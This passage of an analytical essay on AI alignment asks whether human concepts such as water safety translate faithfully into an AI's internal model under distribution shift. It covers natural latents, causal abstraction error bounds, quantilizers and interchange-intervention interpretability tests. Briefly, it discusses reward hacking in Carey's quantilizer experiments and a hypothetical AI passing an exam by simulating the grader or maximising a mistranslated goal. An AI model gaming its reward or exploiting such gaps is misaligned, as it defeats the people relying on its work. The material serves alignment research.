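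Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable chunk gives the temperature of the whole, so temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant chunk, so temperature also mediates. If an AI predicts the gas as well as we do, the temperature must be a function of any latent the AI uses to account for the link between the chunks.

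The guarantee is relative to the distribution the two agents share, and the words "at equilibrium" already restrict that distribution. Suppose Bob's latent is the complete state of both halves of a room. He could translate "temperature" as the temperature of the left half, the right half or the average of the two. All three are correct at equilibrium. In the half-frozen room they give −60, 100 and 20 °C, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them because that room had negligible probability under the shared distribution. The first two translations at least show that half of the room is uninhabitable, but Bob's past observations gave him no reason to prefer them.

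A second example shows that a translation can be good on average but poor in some cases. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails is more common, and then does the same again with the same coin. If every bias is equally likely, seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, so the majority is nearly redundant. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. But nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where it is close to a full bit. If an AI minted only fair coins, knowing the bias would not help predict the majority.

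The theorem also assumes exact agreement about the observables, and close agreement is not always enough. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and its output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Their distributions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, but the whole message is a natural latent for Alice and an empty latent is natural for Bob. Each latent satisfies the conditions to within roughly a billionth of a bit.

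The problem is partly repaired if both agents build their latents by resampling each part of the data given the rest. What their latents imply about the data then differs by only about 100 bits on average. A general bound exists for this construction, but it weakens as the number of variables grows. One commenter doubted that the original result was a defect, since a small piece of evidence can rightly change how we divide up a system. That is a fair point about learning, but the example still shows a risk for value transfer, because an AI that cuts the cable moves Alice from the world she expected to the one Bob expected in a single action.

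A latent can also be natural under several distributions at once. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a latent that is natural under a mixture of distributions is approximately natural under each of them if small changes in their weights do not affect how well it satisfies the conditions. The error under one distribution is at most the mixture's error divided by that distribution's weight. If a distribution has a weight of one in a million, the bound on its error is therefore a million times the mixture's error, and there is no bound for a distribution outside the mixture.

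Much of what people value may not be redundant. If happy and rigged smiles look the same, happiness can't be determined from pictures of faces, so it isn't a natural latent over them. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that an AI predicting the pictures perfectly has any variable from which one could recover happiness.

### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers the possibility that human concepts have no faithful and reasonably short translation into an AI's model. He thinks the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects roughly this, but himself gives it a probability of about 10–20%. If it is true, Wentworth thinks nearly every technical hope for alignment fails, including the hope that an AI could follow instructions as we mean them.

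A commenter, ozziegooen, replied that an AI able to reason about people must be able to understand their concepts, and could then optimise for them if it wanted to. Wentworth answered with the example of an AI that models everything as quantum fields. Its simulation includes humans and, implicitly, their concepts, but the AI doesn't use those concepts to think. To act on a human instruction, it would need that instruction specified in terms of quantum fields. Wentworth stressed that he was playing devil's advocate and did not expect real AIs to work like this.

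Ozziegooen expected such an AI to switch to human concepts when it needed them, as physicists solve simple mechanics problems without relativity. Wentworth saw no reason it would, since it could pass an exam by simulating the grader and choosing whichever answer earned the marks. Ozziegooen then asked why it matters which concepts the AI uses if it performs just as well. Wentworth answered that performing well means achieving the goal as the AI represents it. If we tell it to optimise a company in a way we would accept, its notions of "company" and "accept" may differ from ours in unfamiliar situations.

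ozziegooen objected that the AI could predict what a person would say if asked whether something counts as the company. Another commenter agreed that this works while there is a person whose answers the AI can predict. Once nobody is there, the AI has to work out what someone would have said, and its training may not have determined what that means. It might have learned to predict a philosopher's opinions, or only the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room, since both fit the training data equally well while the philosopher is there.

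This is the kind 2 problem again, with quantum fields in place of water. Ozziegooen's proposal also resembles the human simulator, so an AI that relied on it could go wrong even when people are present if it took actions they would misjudge.

Another critic found the quantum AI unconvincing because an AI trained on large amounts of English has a strong incentive to learn a good translation between its concepts and ours. Developers also test models on data held back from training, and would notice and fix a model that failed on it. This is a good reason to expect translations that work across the range of things people write about. The reply was that some of the relevant data will never exist. Held-back examples come from the same sources as the training examples, so they can't reveal a difference that appears only when there is no person to supply the answer.

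In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky took a milder view than the one Wentworth had attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find a recognisable concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, such as "easy to understand", and he counts human values among these. Another commenter thought that an AI would need some representation of human values just to predict human behaviour. If so, a usable state map may already exist inside such an AI, but people would still have to pick it out from the other maps that fit everything they have ever said.

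## Is there a workable requirement between one distribution and all of them?

Requiring agreement only under the past distribution allows kind 2, while requiring it under every distribution excludes temperature and fluid flow. Two obvious compromises are to accept a coarse model that is wrong by a limited amount, or to require agreement only for a limited set of distributions.

### Approximate abstraction

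Beckers and colleagues think that abstract scientific models generally capture the systems they describe only approximately. Their running example is a coarse model that summarises detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific. One of the model's temperature states is recognisably El Niño, but the model's predictions match the detailed maps only roughly.

To measure such errors, they choose a distance d between coarse states. They then compare the two routes from the detailed model to a coarse state, in one context u and under one intervention i:

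**error(u, i) = d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )**

The errors can be combined into a single number in several ways. In each case, the number used is the smallest that any suitable context map τ_U can achieve.

| Measure | Over contexts | Over interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Largest error | Largest error |
| Expected error | Average, weighted by Pr_L | Largest of these averages |
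| Chance of a serious error | Probability that the error is at least β | Largest of these probabilities |
| Expected error with likely methods | Average, weighted by Pr_L | Average over the detailed interventions behind each coarse one, then the largest of these |

The worst-case measure relaxes τ-abstraction to allow error, and it is zero exactly when the coarse model is a τ-abstraction. It doesn't use probabilities, whereas the other measures depend on the distribution.

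Suppose the distance between any two different coarse states is 1, and kind 2 counts as clean. The worst-case error of the human's water model is 1, even if kind 2 has never occurred. If the source delivers kind 2 with probability 0.01, the expected error is 0.01.

The right distance depends on the purpose. Beckers and colleagues imagine two researchers with the same data, one who doesn't care about errors in gender and one who doesn't care about errors in height. For value transfer, the distance should presumably be large wherever people care about the difference.

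This choice can have odd effects. Suppose that a mistake about health counts as 1 and a mistake about the label "clean" or "dirty" counts as 0.1. With the original three interventions, the best context map now pairs the context "kind 2" with V = dirty. The human's model gives (dirty, ill), the coarsened outcome is (clean, ill), and the error is only 0.1. But this applies only if somebody tells the human to treat the water as dirty. Anyone who judged it by eye would set V to clean and expect good health. If we add "supply kind 2" to the interventions, the error returns to 1, because the translated intervention sets V to clean.

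The last measure in the table is for cases where people know what they did in coarse terms but not in detail. Like the reader who described the half-frozen room, Beckers and colleagues would average over the detailed interventions that could have produced the coarse one, weighting each by the probability that it was the one used. A heater with a fan, for example, will most likely produce an even temperature. They argue that abstractions are often meant to leave out rare boundary cases.

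They also state that the expected error is zero exactly when the two models give matching distributions, but zero expected error is a stricter condition because it compares the models context by context. For example, suppose an alarm has a fault that reverses its behaviour half of the time. A coarse model in which disasters have no effect on the alarm gives the right distribution for both "force a disaster" and "prevent a disaster". But in every context it is wrong about one of the two, so its expected error is at least one half.

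### What a small error is worth after a shift

A low expected error under the old distribution gives some protection under a new one. Fix a context map and an intervention, and let B be the set of contexts in which the two routes lead to different coarse states. Suppose that B had probability ε under the old distribution, and that no context has become more than k times likelier. Then

**Pr_new(B) = Σ Pr_new(u) ≤ Σ k × Pr_old(u) = kε, summing over the contexts u in B**

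The same argument shows that the expected error grows at most k-fold. People have to update their own probabilities with the context map, as they do with a uniform transformation.

In the water example, B contains only the context "kind 2". If its probability rises from 1% to 90%, then ε = 1% and k = 90, so the bound is 90%, which is also the actual probability of error. No better bound is possible in general, because a shift can always put the extra probability on the contexts where the model fails. To keep the probability of error below 5% in this example, k would have to stay below 5.

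Testing can show that ε is small. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/n. After a million glasses of water without an error, ε is probably below three in a million, and the probability of error would stay below 3% even after a 10,000-fold shift. But if kind 2 had a probability of one in ten million, a plant that raised it to 90% would multiply its probability by nine million. If kind 2 had been impossible before, no finite k would describe the change, and the bound would not limit the error at all.

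The bound also fails if we measure ε by comparing distributions. For the faulty alarm, ε would then be 0, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the old distribution. Fixing the fault makes the fault-free contexts only twice as likely, so the bound is still 2 × 0 = 0, but the coarse model is now badly wrong. An exact transformation therefore doesn't guarantee even a small error after a small shift.

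A shift can also be larger than it looks when contexts and methods are considered separately. When Beckers and colleagues average over both, they assume that the choice of method doesn't depend on the context. Suppose there are fifty kinds of clean water, used equally often. Each kind makes ill only people with one particular allergy, each allergy affects one person in a hundred, and nobody has two. If people get their water at random, 1% fall ill. An AI that gave every allergic person the one kind that harms them would raise this to 50%. Each harmful combination of allergy and water would become fifty times likelier, even if each allergy remained as common and each kind of water was used as often as before. So k has to apply to contexts and methods together.

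### Quantilizers

Some AI designs limit k. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q, weighting each action by its base probability. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

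The quantilizer samples only from a share q of the base distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. The same limit applies to the resulting states, because a state's probability is a sum over the actions that could lead to it, and each term grows by a factor of at most 1/q. So if the human's model would err with probability ε when the base distribution chooses the action, it errs with probability at most ε/q when the quantilizer does. Taylor's own result bounds expected cost, which is at most 10 times that of the base distribution for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

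Suppose a person in the AI's position would open the kind 2 plant with probability 0.1%. A pure maximizer that wrongly values kind 2 as clean water may open it with certainty. A 0.01-quantilizer will open it with probability at most 10%. If no person would ever open the plant, the quantilizer won't either.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out what the guarantee requires. An agent that sometimes takes actions with base probability zero has no guarantee, because the base distribution gives no information about their hidden harms. The guarantee also fails if the part of people's preferences missing from the agent's utility function can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, because large gains could then offset large losses in the average, much as opposite errors cancelled out for the alarm.

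Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's stated reward differed from the true one. In a pinball game, for example, the true score penalised a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks and did badly on the true one, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better in a task with a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from a sample of human play and could only approximate the distribution they were meant to follow.

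The limit also weakens with repetition. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes six decisions separately, a particular sequence of six actions can become up to 10⁶ times more likely than under the base distribution. This helps explain why ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI reports.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The chooser has to trust the heap as a whole, though not any particular apple, which raises the essay's question of where such trusted distributions come from. Human behaviour is a natural candidate, but people also do new things, and ε has to include the coarse model's errors about those.

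*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that this kind of caution, limiting how hard an agent optimises, would significantly reduce the agent's performance and is unlikely to improve safety enough to justify the loss.

### Distributionally robust abstractions

Felekis and colleagues still require agreement, but only over a limited set of distributions. They choose one set of relevant distributions for the low-level model and another for the high-level model. A state map passes if the two models agree under every allowed intervention, for every pair of distributions taken one from each set. In practice, they look for a state map that comes as close to this as possible.

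Each set is a ball around the distribution estimated from data. Its radius is a *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Moving a share p of the probability by a distance D counts as a Wasserstein distance of D × √p. A ball of radius 1 therefore allows moving all of the probability by 1, or 1% of it by 10.

Unlike the bound kε, such a ball can include states that have never occurred. Suppose that the distance between kinds 1 and 2 is 1 and that the past distribution was 90% kind 1 and 10% kind 3. A plant that replaces all of kind 1 with kind 2 moves the distribution by √0.9, or about 0.95, which is within a ball of radius 1. But a ball of radius 0.1 allows only 1% of the water to change from kind 1 to kind 2, so we could infer little about the plant from a guarantee for that ball.

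The training procedure pits a learner against an adversary. The state map is a matrix T that turns each list of detailed values into a list of coarse ones. In both the detailed and the coarse model, each variable equals a function of its causes plus a noise term.

1. Estimate the noise in each observation by subtracting what the model's equations predict.
2. Let the adversary shift the noise in both models, within the two radii, to make the average error over the interventions as large as possible.
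3. Adjust T to reduce that error.
4. Repeat until the error stops changing.

So the procedure minimises, over all matrices T, the largest error that any pair of distributions in the two balls can cause. Theorem 4.2 gives an upper limit for this worst-case error:

**worst-case error ≤ average over interventions of ( R_H + m_i + R_L × ‖T‖ )²**

Here m_i is the mismatch between the two routes on the original data under intervention i. R_L and R_H are the two radii, each multiplied by the square root of the number of samples. ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a list of values. If m_i is 10 for every intervention, R_H is 3, R_L is 4 and ‖T‖ is 2, the squared error is 100 without a shift and at most (3 + 10 + 8)² = 441 with one. A map with large weights is riskier because it magnifies changes in the detailed state.

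For the general version of Felekis and colleagues' method, the theorem can understate what a change in the background would do to a causal model. Its formula adds each shift in the noise to the variable that the noise belongs to, but leaves that variable's effects unchanged. Suppose that X = U₁ and Y = 10X + U₂. If U₁ rises by 1, X rises by 1 and Y by 10, but the formula includes only the change in X. In their separate versions for linear models, the equations do carry the shift forward.

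### How well the method works

Felekis and colleagues gave every method the causal graphs, the allowed interventions and the intervention map, so each method had to learn only the state map. They trained each method on data from a single distribution per model, then added random noise to the test data. The non-robust method in the table is the robust method with both radii set to zero. The "theoretical radius" comes from a formula, and the "best radius" is the one that performed best in each setting.

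| Test | Non-robust | Theoretical radius | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiLUCAS, no corruption | 309.8 | 470.1 | 311.2 |
| LiLUCAS, full corruption | 1,290.7 | 2,928.4 | 981.6 |
| LiLUCAS, some interventions mistranslated | 305.5 | 459.1 | 304.1 |
| LiLUCAS, non-linear equations | 338.7 | 500.1 | 327.4 |
| Battery manufacturing, full corruption | 320.2 ± 148.2 | 297.2 ± 167.8 | 268.4 ± 141.8 |
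| Coloured digits, full corruption | 22,200.7 | 215.0 | 48.2 |

(The figures are average errors, so lower is better, and one can compare them only within a row. For LiLUCAS, the last column uses a radius of 4 throughout.)

In LiLUCAS, a simulated model of lung cancer diagnosis whose six variables are reduced to three, robustness barely increased the error when nothing had changed, provided that one used the best radius. In a smaller linear model of smoking and cancer, robustness raised the error from 1.25 to 1.74 without corruption but lowered it from 6.74 to 2.37 under full corruption.

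The battery data come from real experiments, and the improvement of about 52 is roughly a third of the variation around each figure.

The most striking result comes from the coloured digits, where the map has to turn a picture of 3,072 numbers into a code of 64. The errors are percentages, apparently relative to the size of the correct code. If so, a map that always returned zero would score about 100%. The robust map with the best radius clearly beats that, but the one with the theoretical radius does worse. The non-robust map's very large error suggests that its large weights magnified the noise, so an ordinary penalty on large weights might achieve some of the same improvement.

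Results from a non-linear version of the lung cancer model also suggest that robust training works partly by preventing overfitting. On the noise used in training, the non-robust map had an error of 2.4 and the robust map 13.5. On fresh noise from the same distribution, the non-robust map's error rose to 16.4 and the robust map's fell to 9.0.

Rotating the digits comes closer to an unfamiliar state than adding noise does. After a 90° rotation, the robust map with the best radius had an error of 30.7%, compared with 3,585.9% for the non-robust map. However, the test first corrected each method's answers so that their average was right, which requires knowing the correct codes. After that correction, even a map that ignored the picture would get the average right.

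The theoretical radius did worse than no robustness at all in every LiLUCAS row of the table and in three of the four linear tests under full corruption. The best radius did much better, but Felekis and colleagues identified it by comparing results on the shifts being tested, which someone who has to choose a radius before an AI acts can't do.

The test with mistranslated interventions is hard to interpret because the errors were slightly lower than with the supposedly correct translation, for both the robust and non-robust methods. The supposedly correct translation is also strange as printed, because it turns "no smoking, force lung cancer" in the detailed model into "prevent lung cancer" in the coarse one.

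### Does an infinite radius give uniformity?

Felekis and colleagues say their framework approaches an exact transformation as the radius shrinks to zero and a uniform one as the radius grows without limit. The first claim is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from their definition.

The definition requires agreement for every pair of distributions, while Beckers and Halpern let us choose the high-level distribution to fit the low-level one. For example, let kind 2 count as dirty, so that the human's model is uniform. Suppose the source delivers either 90% or 80% kind 1, and the rest is kind 3. The human's distributions are then 90% clean and 80% clean. Each low-level distribution has a matching high-level one, but the definition also pairs 90% kind 1 with 80% clean. The two models disagree on that pair, so the human's model fails the definition even though nothing is wrong with it.

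In general, any two high-level distributions in the set must match the same coarsened outcome, so they must give identical predictions under every allowed intervention. Any two low-level distributions must likewise give identical outcomes after coarsening. The definition can therefore hold exactly only if the permitted changes don't affect anything the coarse model describes. Enlarging the sets leads to a requirement far stricter than uniformity.

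The training procedure has the same problem. Let both R_L and R_H equal R. The adversary can shift the two models in opposite directions and produce a squared error of at least R²(1 + ‖T‖)². A map that sends every detailed state to zero has a worst-case error of at most (R + m)², where m is its largest mismatch on the original data. A map T can do as well as that only if

**R(1 + ‖T‖) ≤ R + m, which means ‖T‖ ≤ m/R**

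As R grows, the best map therefore shrinks towards zero. In the limit, it gives every detailed state the same coarse label, which is undesirable in a uniform abstraction. The linear experiments don't seem to have come near this limit, since radii of 4 and 8 gave almost the same errors. But with the coloured digits, a larger radius was not always better. The error under full corruption fell from 60.3% at a radius of 8 to 48.2% at 20, then rose to 132.9% at 40 and 214.9% at the theoretical radius of 61.7.

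Considering all pairs of distributions makes sense when the detailed and coarse data come from different sources. In the battery example, one laboratory supplied the detailed measurements and another the coarse ones. Both distributions are uncertain, and an error in one needn't come with a matching error in the other. Felekis and colleagues also want to avoid assuming a known context map. But in value transfer, both models describe the same world, so if an AI changes the detailed distribution, the coarse one should change with it. The noise tests also leave out this dependence, because they corrupt the detailed and coarse data separately.

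### Letting the coarse distribution follow

Applying the condition for a uniform transformation only to a chosen set A of low-level distributions gives a requirement between exactness and uniformity. If A contains only the past distribution, this is the equation for an exact transformation, and if A contains all low-level distributions, it is full uniformity.

The alarm example shows that requirements between one distribution and all of them can be useful. Suppose a fault reverses the alarm with probability f, and the only allowed interventions are forcing a disaster and preventing one. The human doesn't know about reversal and assumes the alarm either works, always rings or never rings. We can match the detailed model by giving "always rings" and "never rings" probability f each, and "works" probability 1 − 2f. The alarm then rings with probability 1 − f after a disaster and f without one,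 just as in the detailed model.

This is possible as long as the fault rate f is at most 50%. If the fault rate is 10%, the human's alarm works with probability 80%. If an AI's changes raise the fault rate to 30%, that probability falls to 40%, and the human's model still gives the right probabilities for both interventions. Above 50%, no choice of probabilities works, so the model isn't uniform. Someone who is sure the fault rate won't exceed 50% doesn't need a uniform model.

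This requirement is also fairly easy to check when both models are known. Mixtures of distributions again have matching mixtures of partners, so checking the alarm at fault rates of 0 and 30% covers every rate in between. More generally, if A consists of all mixtures of a finite list of distributions, it is enough to check the list. Felekis and colleagues regard uniform abstraction as infeasible to learn because it would take data from infinitely many distributions, but that difficulty arises only when the models' agreement has to be learned from data.

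In the water example, the requirement must also allow some error, because even a trace of kind 2 makes the human's model fail if kind 2 counts as clean. If people accept an error probability of 5%, the human's model passes for every distribution in which kind 2 makes up at most 5% of the supply.

### Can past data determine which distributions to include?

Felekis and colleagues give a theoretical radius for choosing A from past data. A ball of this radius around the observed samples contains the true distribution with high probability. For N samples of d variables, with d > 2, the radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d).

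The radius shrinks very slowly as samples are added when there are many variables. Halving it takes 2^d times as many samples, which is 64 times as many for six variables and more than 10⁹²⁴ times as many for the 3,072 numbers in a coloured picture. The formula also contains constants that depend on the unknown distribution. Felekis and colleagues set these by hand, using larger values for some of the harder problems.

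Even with better constants, the rule would not be suitable for an AI that changes the world. The theorem protects against having too few samples from the distribution that produced the data. With unlimited data, the radius would be zero because the past distribution would be known exactly. Studying the water supply more carefully would therefore shrink the radius and give people less protection against the plant.

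No other rule that uses only past data can solve this problem. Two towns could have identical water records while an AI is about to open the plant in only one of them. Any such rule gives both towns the same set of distributions. If that set is large enough for the town where the plant will open, it makes the requirement needlessly strict for the other.

The towns differ in what the AI is able and likely to do. If the pipes from the plant can carry at most 5% of the town's supply, kind 2 can't exceed 5%. An engineer could establish this limit before anyone has sampled the new water. But the limit holds only while the AI can't lay more pipes, and it covers only the kinds of water somebody thought to include in the model.

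## Do causal abstractions found in neural networks hold on unfamiliar inputs?

So far the AI's detailed model has been a list of equations. Whatever causal model a real AI has is contained in the numbers inside a trained neural network and isn't written out as equations, so people would have to find the state map by experimenting with inputs they choose.

### Swapping one internal value

The standard experiment is the *interchange intervention*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2021. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply it to language models that complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The coarse model has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Its answer is the other person. To find out whether some part of the network plays the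 role of this variable, one can proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on a *base* input, such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The giver is the second person, and the right answer is Juana.
2. Run it on a *source* input, such as "Tom and Ann bought a kite. Tom gave it to". Here the giver is the first person. Record the value of the chosen part of the network.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the chosen part with the recorded value and let the rest of the network continue from there.
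4. Make the same swap in the coarse model. The names are still Juana and Kristi, but the giver is now the first person, so the answer is Kristi.

If the network also answers "Kristi", the two models agree on this pair of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which they agree:

**accuracy = share of pairs (b, s) in D for which N(b; R ← R(s)) = H(b; V ← V(s))**

N is the network's answer, H is the coarse model's answer, R is the chosen part of the network, V is the coarse variable, and D is the collection of pairs that somebody ran.

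Networks often spread a value over many neurons. Suppose a network stores a value as the sum of two neurons' activations, which are 3 and 1 for the base input and 1 and 5 for the source. The swap should take the sum from the source (6) and keep the difference from the base (2), which sets the activations to 4 and 2. *Distributed alignment search* looks for such combinations. It adjusts a rotation of the network's activations until swaps in the rotated coordinates change the answers as the coarse model predicts on a set of training pairs.

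A swap changes what the network computes, but not the world. We could copy "kind 1" over "kind 3" inside an AI and see whether its forecast changes from "ill" to "well". We would learn about the AI's model, but not whether that model is right about the water.

### What the accuracy score covers

Each input to the network is a context, and each swap is an allowed intervention. Uniformity would require the coarse model and the network to agree on every possible pair of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 3 × 10⁷⁰ inputs of 15 fragments and about 10¹⁴¹ pairs of them, so any experiment covers only a tiny sample. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explicitly defines abstraction relative to a chosen dataset, so a coarse model is an abstraction of a network if the two agree on all pairs in that dataset.

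Unlike exactness, the score compares the models pair by pair, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out as they did for the faulty alarm. A score of 99% means an error rate of 1% under the distribution that supplied the pairs, and the earlier bound on the error rate after a shift applies here too. But each pair contains two inputs, so if a change in the world makes some inputs ten times more likely, pairs of them become a hundred times more likely, and the bound rises from 1% to 100%.

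Where the errors occur also matters. Suppose an abstraction holds for a pair of inputs when both come from a region containing 90% of inputs, and fails for all other pairs. Its score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, but it would be 100% if all inputs came from inside the region and zero if they all came from outside. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the inputs for which an interpretation works from those for which it doesn't, and look for what distinguishes them. This is more informative than a single score, but it can only describe regions that somebody has sampled.

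### Tests on changed inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an abstraction found on ordinary inputs remains useful on altered ones. They used five tasks and worked mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each task, they took a coarse model from earlier research and located its variables in the network with distributed alignment search. They then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol in a question about prices.

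Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies the internal value that the network computes for an altered input into its runs on several ordinary inputs that it is known to handle correctly. If the answers change as the coarse model predicts, the network has probably computed the right variable, and the method predicts that its answer to the altered input is correct. The table compares this method with using the network's confidence in its answer. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

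| Task | Change | Network's accuracy before and after | Best confidence score | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the gift? | Names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Is the price in the range? | Another currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Recalling facts | Different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
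| Following an instruction | Rephrased prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. This is good evidence that the coarse variables correspond to something the network uses. Probes trained on other internal features often did well on ordinary inputs but failed on altered ones.

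The results show that a way to tell where the abstraction fails still worked after the changes, but they don't show that the abstraction itself still held. The coarse model of the gift task always gives the right answer, so the two models disagree whenever the network answers wrongly, even without a swap. When Huang and colleagues rephrased the sentences, the network's accuracy on this task fell from 98% to 71%. The abstraction therefore failed on at least 29% of the rephrased inputs, compared with at least 2% before, although only the wording had changed.

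The design also tests new values only by copying them into runs on ordinary inputs. An unfamiliar input could interfere with how the network uses a correctly computed value, and these swaps would not reveal that.

High interchange accuracy on ordinary inputs only partly indicates which internal variable to trust. Huang and colleagues found that variables with higher accuracy generally better predicted whether the network's answers were correct, but this pattern did not hold once accuracy was close to 100%. Some values in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

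Ordinary held-out test data can miss a failure completely. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) trained image networks on coloured digits. The intended rule depends on whether digits are 5 or more, but a rule based on colour gives the same answers on the training images. Networks trained on up to 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the experimenters changed a single digit or a single colour, the networks disagreed with the intended rule half of the time, because they had learned the colour rule.

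### Maps that can fit anything

These experiments restrict the map between network and coarse model to rotations, which are linear. The definition of abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter and colleagues prove that without the restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be mapped onto any coarse model of that task, so the test cannot rule out any of these models.

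The proof relies mainly on two properties. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the activations always contain enough information to work out any coarse variable. Each layer also has, for every possible answer, some activations that lead to it. A sufficiently intricate map can therefore do most of the computation in place of the network, by storing the coarse variable in one coordinate and converting the result of every swap into activations that lead to the answer the coarse model requires.

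This fit covers every input, so it meets the condition for a uniform transformation, at least for swaps of values that some input can produce. If the map may be arbitrarily complicated, then agreement in every context is no evidence that a network computes anything like the coarse model. This adds to the earlier problem of choosing between state maps, because even the wrong coarse model can meet the condition.

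The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from data or that a learned one would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' experiments give a mixed answer:

- **Memorised pairs.** For one coarse model of a small network, a flexible map reached over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training pairs. When they trained it on 1,280,000 pairs, it did not exceed 55% even on those pairs.
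- **New sentences with familiar names.** On the gift task, flexible maps reached 100% on held-back sentences for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing at all.
- **New names.** When the test sentences used names absent from training, Sutter and colleagues could no longer find a fit for the random network. In the fully trained network, which had 410 million parameters, the flexible map still fitted perfectly.

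The main text reports only that the learned map fails on new names, but the appendix shows that it failed in the random network and not in the trained one. This difference is encouraging because it means unfamiliar inputs can expose at least some empty fits that ordinary held-out data miss.

However, passing such a test doesn't show that the coarse model is the right one. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to use a known procedure for deciding whether "A and B, or B and C" is true, where each letter stands for the statement that two inputs are equal. One procedure first works out "A and B" and "B and C", while another starts with B and "A or C". Both always give the same final answer, but they have different inner variables.

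With linear maps, the correct coarse model scored 100% in both networks. The wrong model scored about 75% in the network trained to use the first procedure and about 65% in the network trained to use the second. With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared in the first network and disappeared completely in the second. All of these scores come from fresh inputs of the same kind as in training, and nobody tried the rival fits on inputs of a new kind.

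One response is to allow only linear maps, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does, partly because a good fit is weaker evidence when the map is flexible. This works if the network encodes the relevant concepts linearly, but a linear map may miss a concept that is encoded nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and recommend judging case by case.

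Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many methods give plausible explanations of random networks, and argue for testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For a state map, useful controls would be fitting the same coarse model to an untrained network and a rival coarse model to the trained one. If those fits are just as good on unfamiliar inputs, the original fit is weak evidence.

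### Could anyone check every input?

A complete check is possible in very small networks. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* examined networks that pass their information through a few on-off values, which made it practical to run every permitted intervention. In a large network, people would need to understand the mechanisms well enough to reason about whole classes of inputs without running each one.

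Two prominent research teams have moved away from the goal of fully understanding neural networks' mechanisms. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued this goal, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly out of concern that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A complete account may still be possible, but without one, anyone who wants to show that an abstraction is uniform in a frontier model has to rely on samples.

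In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image network. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, he finds that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers have less need for flexible maps, and empty fits are less of a problem. But people usually work out what a neuron represents from the inputs that activate it, so a label like "clean water" could still be wrong for kind 2.

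### Tasks and values

People thought of all the unfamiliar inputs in these experiments. Huang and colleagues picked changes that researchers commonly use to stress-test language models, and kept those that clearly lowered accuracy. A misspelt word or a new currency symbol is much less novel than a substance that nobody has made before. We can't estimate from these results how often an abstraction would fail in states that an AI creates and nobody has imagined.

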